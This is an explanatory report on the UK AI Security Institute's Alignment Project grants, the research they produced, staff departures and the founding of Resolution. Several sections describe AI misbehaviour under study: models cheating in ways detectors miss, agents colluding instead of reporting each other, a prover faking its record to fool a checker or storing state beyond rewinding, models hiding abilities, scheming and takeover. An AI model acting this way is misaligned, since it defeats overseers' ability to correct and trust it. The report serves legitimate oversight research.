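Linglong Kong, also at Amii, is studying what happens after developers find a fault in a released model. They can train the model further on corrected examples while people are using it, a method called online fine-tuning. Kong wants to know how few examples this takes when a behaviour resists correction, and whether developers can rely on the result. Developers can correct only the faults they catch. If a detector catches 900 out of 1,000 cases of cheating, training on those 900 might teach the model to stop cheating, or to cheat in ways the detector misses. The detector's results would look like success in both cases. According to Brooks,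 the project should help establish whether corrective training can be trusted to keep AI systems safe or whether they need more fundamental safeguards.

### Games, particle physics and preferences

Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute is using game theory to look for guarantees about groups of AI agents. Suppose two agents can cheat on a task. If both keep quiet about it, each gains 3 points, but an agent that reports the other gets 5. If they work together only once, each does better by reporting. If they expect to keep working together, keeping quiet can be the better choice, because 3 points per task soon adds up to more than a single 5. A developer who relies on agents to watch each other therefore needs to know how long they will work together and what they remember.

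Yonatan Kahn, a Toronto physicist whom Amii also lists at the Vector Institute, wants to test theories of learning using simulated particle physics. Nobody knows the exact process that produces human text, so it is hard to tell whether a language model has learned that process or a shortcut that usually works. In a simulation, the physicist sets the properties of the particles and can check whether a network has recovered them. The link to alignment is indirect, but many arguments about misaligned systems depend on which of several possible rules a network learns.

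Two of the Stanford projects address the same issue more directly. *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, from Stanford's management science and engineering department, describes Ben Van Roy's plan for a general mathematical model of how training can produce a catastrophically misaligned system. John Duchi leads the other project, working with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari to study what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences.

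More data is not always the answer to Duchi's question. Suppose raters compare 10,000 pairs of answers, and in every pair the more accurate answer is also the more flattering one. The choices used to train the model then don't show whether the raters wanted accuracy or flattery, and another 10,000 pairs of the same kind won't help. A few hundred pairs in which the flattering answer is wrong might show which they wanted, provided the raters notice the mistake.

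### Checking a model by rewinding it

Chen, Kalai and Xi's *How to Avoid Debate* replaced the two debaters with a single untrusted AI system for computations that are robust, meaning the result stays the same if a small share of the human judgements behind it change. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) found a much more efficient way to check such computations. The Alignment Project and the US National Science Foundation supported this later work.

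Robustness makes spot checks effective. Suppose a model combines a million judgements that a human expert could make, and its conclusion would survive changes to 30% of them. To defend a false conclusion, the model has to misstate more than 300,000 judgements. Each judgement the expert checks at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being misstated, and the chance that 80 checks find no misstatement is at most 0.7⁸⁰, which is less than one in two trillion. The expert would need no more checks for a billion judgements.

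The model could still cheat by making up its record as it goes along, giving true answers when the expert looks at a judgement and false ones when the checker tests whether the conclusion follows from the judgements. Guan and colleagues prevent this by saving the model's state once it has settled on its record. The checker asks for one piece of the record, then restores the saved state before asking for another. The model has no memory of the other questions, so it can't fit its answers to them, and the same record has to pass every test.

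Existing proof systems usually use cryptography to hold the prover to a fixed record. Guan and colleagues would rather not depend on cryptography, partly because AI is putting its underlying assumptions under more scrutiny. They cite recent AI results that are still under review. If those results hold, they refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard some problems are to solve, and lead to a faster attack on a problem that much of today's encryption relies on.

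For a computation with an input of length *n*, an output of length *m* and *S* steps, the costs are roughly as follows, where ε is the share of judgements that can change without affecting the result:

| | Grows roughly with |
|---|---|
| Human judgements checked | 1/ε |
| Checker's other work | n + m + 1/ε |
| Model's work | n + m + S + 1/ε |

The checker must also read the description of the computation once beforehand, but it can then reuse what it stores for any number of inputs. The guarantee holds even if the model has unlimited computing power.

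The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits, using the same kind of judge as the 2018 debate experiment, a program that guesses a digit from six pixels. The program made guesses from up to 67 million different six-pixel views of one picture, and a majority vote of those guesses decided whether the picture showed a given digit. The checker needed a median of 74 to 80 guesses at every vote size, about 840,000 times fewer than the full vote used at the largest size.

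The gain in computing time was smaller. Checking was slower than redoing the vote until there were about seven million views, and at 67 million it took about an eighth as long. This comparison understates the method's benefit, because the researchers had stored the program's guesses in advance and looking one up takes almost no time. With a human expert giving the answers, the method would save time on far smaller computations. However, the prover took about 60 times as long as the plain vote.

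Every run used an honest prover, so the experiment measured the resources required and did not test security, which the proof addresses. The researchers had also selected the 50 pictures for robustness, so the vote on each was fairly one-sided.

Robustness is probably the hardest condition to meet in practice. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and decides which laws the company has broken. One email can determine the answer. If any one of 500 pages could change the verdict, the expert has to read nearly all of them. Other theorists have proved that no method of this kind can avoid the problem for every computation.

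The protection also fails if the model can store information somewhere that the checker doesn't rewind. A chatbot on a closed machine would be fairly easy to rewind completely, but an agent with access to email or the internet would not.

### Training on documents about good behaviour

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examines a method that Anthropic and OpenAI have both studied. Developers can't show a model every situation it will meet, so in alignment midtraining they first train it on many documents that describe how it should behave, and then on examples of good answers. They hope the model will infer the right motives from the examples and act on them in new situations.

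The researchers, most of them at the nonprofit Arcadia Impact, invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. They gave some models documents about clerks who follow a charter that shares out work fairly and never mentions price, and gave others documents about clerks who always hire the cheapest crew. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which the right crew under the charter was also the cheapest, so the examples fitted either motive. Finally, they tested the models on cases where the charter and the price conflicted.

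With only these ambiguous examples, midtraining worked well. One version of the largest model, which has 110 billion parameters, followed the charter in 90% of cases after midtraining on 190 million tokens (word fragments) of charter documents. Another version, midtrained on the same amount of text about profit, chose the cheapest crew in 92% of cases. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive, charter-following fell to 13% and profit-seeking to 46%.

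The result is less surprising than those percentages suggest, because the other 98% of the examples gave the model no information about which motive was right. The 164 conflicting examples were the only direct evidence it got at that stage, and they all favoured the same motive. Training at a real company would probably include examples on both sides. Baines and colleagues tried that too, with 10% of the examples favouring each motive, and both motives still weakened. The size of the effect worries me less than how hard it was to see. In ordinary conversation, the model that followed the charter 13% of the time described and endorsed it about as readily as the one that followed it 90% of the time.

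Another experiment tested whether models would follow rules they had only read about. The charter had seven clauses, and the final examples demonstrated five of them. The largest model followed the other two in 53% of cases, against 19% without the charter documents. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Many of the documents contained worked examples of these two clauses, and the gains shrank when the researchers replaced the worked examples with general descriptions. The smaller gains matter because midtraining would be most valuable for behaviour nobody can demonstrate in advance.

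Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In a separate set of runs, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the final training stage used written examples, but by only 8 when it used reinforcement learning without visible reasoning. Some models that did reason in writing quoted the charter word for word but still picked the cheap crew.

Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once because midtraining is expensive, and their main setting is much simpler than the situations a real assistant faces. They did find a similar weakness in an invented programming language, where models became less likely to follow the undemonstrated rules as training on the others continued. They also note that frontier labs may have better unpublished methods.

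The paper is some evidence that the fund's backers have not kept grantees away from awkward subjects. Anthropic has reported that documents about its principles improve Claude's behaviour in situations outside the training examples, but Baines and colleagues concluded that the public evidence doesn't show that midtraining can solve the core difficulties of aligning powerful systems. They also asked for more openness about how companies use it.

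### How much was due by December 2026

The economists have also produced a preliminary draft of a paper, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), about AI agents that can hide abilities but can't fake ones they lack. Including this one, the 12 projects had produced three papers by early December, about nine months after most of the grants could have started.

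A six-month project that began in March 2026 would have finished in September. A one-year project would run until March 2027, and a two-year project until March 2028. A team that first spent four months hiring would have had about five months to work by December, which is enough for early experiments but rarely for a finished paper.

Three is also a minimum, because machine learning conferences usually review papers anonymously and authors often leave out acknowledgements until a paper is accepted. A team that submitted a paper in September may not name its funder until early 2027.

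The papers on rewinding and midtraining both came from people already working on closely related problems. Kalai and Xi had co-written the earlier paper on single-prover checking, and members of the Arcadia team had published work in June on training models with deliberate faults. Both projects also had another funder, the National Science Foundation for one and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, for the other. The Alignment Project may have made the work faster or larger, but some of it would probably have happened anyway. Its effect should be easier to see in projects that bring new people into the field, but those projects need the most time before they publish.

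## Staff departures and the missing second round, May to December 2026

In February 2026 the British government said the Alignment Project would open a second round that summer. The round had not opened by early December, and several of the people behind the first round had left AISI to start their own research organisation.

Irving announced in May that he was leaving AISI. He gave family reasons on naml.us for moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area, where he planned to start a nonprofit for alignment research while continuing to advise AISI. He called AISI his favourite job so far and urged experienced researchers to apply for it. He later told 80,000 Hours that the move was better for his partner. He mentioned no quarrel with AISI or the fund's backers in either account.

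On 10 June Irving and six co-founders launched the nonprofit under the name Sequent, which they later changed to Resolution. Two of the six, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, came from AISI's Alignment Team. The other four came from Timaeus, a research group that uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how neural networks learn. More researchers from the Alignment Team also joined the nonprofit. AISI has not published the team's size, so outsiders can't tell what share of it left.

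AISI's leadership changed in August. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped set up the institute, was its new director. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, went back to the intelligence agency GCHQ.

By then the UK AI Security Institute had posted a notice on the fund's website saying that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to run further academic grant programmes. The notice gives no date for these programmes and does not commit the institute to covering alignment. They may also exclude companies, which were eligible in the first round, because the notice describes them as academic. The institute has not formally wound up the fund, and the website still describes what applicants can receive and says the backers may consider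 projects above £1 million in the future.

On 30 November 2026, The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* that AISI saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems.

### Who looks after the 60 grants

AISI does not appear to have named a new head for its alignment work. In October it advertised eight openings, only one of them under alignment. The job was to lead a team working on the risks of AI agents and ways to reduce them, which is quite different from the mathematical proofs in the fund's agenda. An earlier advert for that team named Benjamin Hilton as hiring manager and Irving as adviser. Hilton may have taken over more of Irving's work, but being the hiring manager for one team does not necessarily make him head of alignment.

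AISI was also inviting expressions of interest from possible research directors. Finding one may take a while. Irving told 80,000 Hours that AISI finds it much easier to hire strong junior people than senior researchers.

The grants should survive the departures, because the contracts are between funders and institutions. The reorganisation of government complicates this slightly, because DSIT signed some of the contracts and UKTN described it as "now scrapped". However, the web page for de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) still placed AISI inside DSIT on 30 November. Government contracts normally pass to a successor department, so payments should continue, though a change of finance staff could delay some of them.

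The researchers' advice from AISI is less secure. Research Sponsors were supposed to follow the funded projects, but AISI has not said how many Sponsors left or who replaced them. The MIT cryptographers who work on checking AI systems by rewinding them would probably manage well without a Sponsor, but an economist new to alignment could lose the only person who regularly explains which assumptions about AI systems are realistic.

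### Why the second round did not open

AISI has given no public reason for the missing second round. The departures, the reorganisation and the £27 million spent in the first round are documented, but any link between them and its absence is inference.

Losing staff would have made a second round hard to run. In the first round, AISI's researchers read over 800 applications and then helped 101 applicants for four weeks. Ten Sponsors sharing those applicants would have had about ten each, on top of their own research. Any staff who remained in the summer of 2026 also had 60 projects to follow. The founders left at about the time the second round was due to open, which fits this explanation.

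A lack of money is the other obvious explanation for the missing second round. The fund had raised over £27 million, and AISI says it awarded over £27 million. Resolution's founders call it the "£30m Alignment Project", which may be rounding. If the fund did raise £30 million, up to £3 million could have been left, enough for six or seven average grants. A larger second round would have needed new pledges. The government presumably expected some, because it promised the second round in the same release that announced OpenAI's contribution.

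AISI's budget does not settle the matter. The AI Security Institute's *About* puts it at £66 million a year. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that in October the government allocated AISI £120 million for testing AI systems, research and technical standards. The article does not mention alignment grants or say what period the money covers. If it covers two years, AISI would get £60 million a year, slightly less than it was already getting.

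I find the loss of staff the more convincing explanation. Philanthropic money for AI safety grew quickly in 2026, and AISI could ask the fund's 15 other backers again, but it could not quickly replace people able to judge a proposal in complexity theory. The two explanations overlap, because persuading backers to give more also takes senior people's time. The new prime minister and new director may also have had other priorities, though neither has said so.

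Irving's strategy had also changed. He told 80,000 Hours that the Alignment Team at AISI had bet on building up the field, while Resolution was "pivoting more to the machines". In his most likely scenario, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives in two to three years. If a second round had opened in July 2026 and taken as long as the first, AISI would have announced the winners in early 2027, and two-year projects would have finished in early 2029. On Irving's timetable, many of the results would have come too late. Someone who expects superintelligence in ten or twenty years, a forecast Irving says he hopes is correct, has much less reason to give up on grants to universities.

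### Resolution's case for theory at scale

Resolution's founders argue that the labs' experiments will not give good grounds for confidence before a superintelligent system exists. The labs find a fault, correct it and watch for the next one. This approach can work well for a long time without showing when it will stop working.

Irving and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed about this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. As Irving recalls it, Amodei thought a model trained on good behaviour would generalise to good behaviour as it grew. Irving was less sure, and later saw a counterexample at DeepMind. Researchers there trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without making racist remarks, but when they then trained it to write poetry, it wrote racist poems. More capable models may generalise better, but Irving thinks the labs rely on this too much.

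His other reason for worry is that developers can't safely learn from every kind of mistake. Suppose one in five attempts to train a superintelligent system goes wrong. If the mistake makes the system weak, the developers notice and try again. If it makes the system misaligned, the system might take over before anyone can correct it. An error rate that is tolerable in capabilities work is therefore disastrous in alignment work.

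Resolution hopes to explain why good behaviour in training should carry over to situations nobody can test. The explanation would come partly from a better theory of how networks learn and partly from proofs that rest on stated assumptions about training, but Resolution does not expect to prove that a real neural network is safe. The founders want to pursue several lines of research at once, including scalable oversight, learning theory and the study of models' personas (groups of traits that tend to occur together), and think that success in one might be enough.

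The case for putting them all in one organisation is that partial success in one field may fill a gap in another. For example, learning theory may show whether ordinary training can reach the honest strategies that debate depends on. People in the same building can talk every day, while separate groups that exchange ideas every six months would get only about six exchanges if superintelligence is three years away.

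The founders also expect that a single large organisation could more easily raise money and pay for strong security. They think labs may refuse to share their most capable models with outsiders who can't keep them secure.

Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, welcomed the project in *Import AI 461*, even though it started from a criticism of companies like his. He considers today's failures manageable because companies can observe and fix them, but wants better methods before AI systems build large parts of their successors.

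Resolution chose to stay outside the labs partly so it can speak freely if it finds that alignment is too hard. The launch post said "we might need to yell". Irving has since said that this phrase was misleading because it made speaking out sound like a last resort. He wants Resolution to publish obstacles as it finds them, as complexity theorists do with results showing that certain kinds of proof cannot settle a famous problem.

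### Using AI to do the research

Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, which would make it large for a theory group but small compared with a frontier lab. It therefore intends to have AI systems do much of the work. Its founders were encouraged by better coding agents and by AI's progress in mathematics, such as the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be one unit apart.

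They expect theory to be easier to automate than experiments. A computer can check whether a proof is correct, which gives an AI system a clear target in training and lets researchers discard bad work with little effort. Experiments then provide a second check on whether the theory describes real models. If each check independently misses one false result in ten, one in a hundred gets past both.

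*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed case against relying on this plan. The same people wrote it, and all of them were at AISI when they published it in May. Two of the four, Pfau and Irving, co-founded Resolution the next month.

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which one generation of AI agents researches how to align the next. Their research produces an overall estimate of how likely the next generation is to be scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, developers release the new agents, which then study their own successors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it.

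The difficulty is with "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", the paper's term for tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Unlike checking a proof, deciding how much an honesty test on a small model shows about a much more capable one is a task of this kind. Training agents to produce research that people approve of will tend to leave the mistakes people don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that nobody would think to look for. One of the paper's examples is an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test what the researchers are looking for.

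A conclusion drawn from many papers can be wrong even if each paper is sound. Suppose the chance that a new model is scheming starts at 50%, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case the papers show nothing. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, or 50 times higher. Agents with the same weights and training are especially likely to share such assumptions, and those assumptions are harder to find in a very large body of research.

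Other sciences have recovered from widely shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory of special relativity led them to drop the idea. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a shared mistake if it leads to the release of a dangerous system.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies, both unfinished. Developers could train agents on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over to harder ones, but they can't confirm this without a way to judge the harder tasks. Or they could use scalable oversight to split a hard judgement into easier ones, but existing methods, including debate, lack a good way to combine the answers when their uncertainties are related.

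The danger is fairly easy to study on a small scale. The paper proposes having one team use an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, also using AI, tries to find them. Researchers could also give agents the notes from a finished project that is too recent to be in their training data, then compare the agents' decisions with those of the people who did the work.

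Proofs solve only part of the problem. An AI system might prove that a training method produces honest answers, where "honest" means that a judge would agree after studying the question for an hour. Even if the proof were correct, that definition could be useless for questions that take a year to understand. The method would also pass an experiment that used the same definition, so the experiment would not be an independent check on the proof. Resolution's founders accept much of this. They write that choosing definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that they are not confident automation will work in time.

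I think the argument is a much stronger case against leaving the final judgement to AI systems than against using them for proofs and experiments. It also means outside researchers have a useful role, because a physicist in Toronto and a statistician in Edmonton are unlikely to share all the blind spots of one group of AI agents in Berkeley.

### $160 million for one organisation

Resolution had hoped to raise $100–150 million at first. In the week of 10 July it announced $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) put this at about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it began as a nonprofit. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs.

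At February's exchange rate, the full grant is worth about £119 million, more than four times the Alignment Project's first round. The base alone is about £81 million, three times the first round. The full sum would pay for about 265 grants of the Project's average size. If it supported 60 staff for three years, it would provide about $890,000 per person per year, including computing. The five researchers at the ELLIS Institute would each have about $60,000 per year if their grant was average-sized.

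The decision was also faster. Resolution and Coefficient Giving took six weeks from their first conversation to a confirmed grant, whereas the Alignment Project announced its winners 23 weeks after applications closed.

Resolution has clear advantages for work that needs many engineers, a lot of computing and frequent changes of direction. If an idea fails in March, Resolution can move people to another in April, whereas a university with a DSIT grant would have to renegotiate its milestones. Resolution can also keep a team together for longer than a six-month or two-year project allows.

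The fund is better at bringing in people who would never join an organisation like Resolution. An economist can spend part of the week on alignment without leaving a permanent job, and a grant can pay a PhD student to work on the project. Resolution does not currently plan to recruit researchers who need substantial mentoring. Its founders acknowledge that it may reduce opportunities for such people by hiring experienced researchers who would otherwise have led other teams.

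Sixty separate teams are also less exposed to one person's mistakes than Resolution is. Its research directors will have considerable freedom, but they report to Irving, and Coefficient Giving is its only funder for now. The difference is limited, though, because Irving's team at AISI also wrote the fund's agenda and chose its shortlist, so the fund and Resolution share several ideas about what alignment needs.

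Resolution's base grant includes a small budget for funding other people's research. This could support a few projects like those researchers might have submitted to a second round, but Resolution has not published the amount.

### Other money for independent research in 2026

The grant to Resolution was part of a much larger expansion in Coefficient Giving's funding. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. The funder expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August. Only part of this money is for alignment research.

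| Recipient | Main funder | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Coefficient Giving | $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional | Not published |
| Redwood Research | Coefficient Giving | Over $70 million | Two years |
| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | $68 million | Three years |
| Alignment Project, first round | 16 backers | Over £27 million (about $36 million) | Mostly up to two years |
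| FAR.AI | Several, including Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences | Over $30 million | Commitments secured in 2025 |
| Jacob Tsimerman's institute | Coefficient Giving | $10 million to start | Not published |

Of the recipients, Redwood works mainly on AI control, and Epoch AI tracks AI progress and does not work on alignment. FAR.AI, whose commitments appear in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), does safety research and helps build the field. Tsimerman, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, wants to get leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. His goal is the closest to the Alignment Project's, and Coefficient Giving approved his funding 12 days after the first conversation.

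OpenAI's $7.5 million was a large gift by the field's standards in February, but by July it was less than 5% of a single grant to a new organisation. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit associated with the company, may eventually give far more. Resolution's founders expected that the foundation and Anthropic's stock market listing could bring "an enormous influx of philanthropic capital", but they were describing a possibility rather than money already awarded.

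For now the field depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, which also supports Arcadia Impact, one of the Alignment Project's grantees. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, several of the largest independent groups would have to look for money at the same time. The Alignment Project was unusual because it drew on governments, companies and philanthropies. Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is now staff time, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. More money would therefore help AISI run a second round only if it could also find people to select and support the projects.
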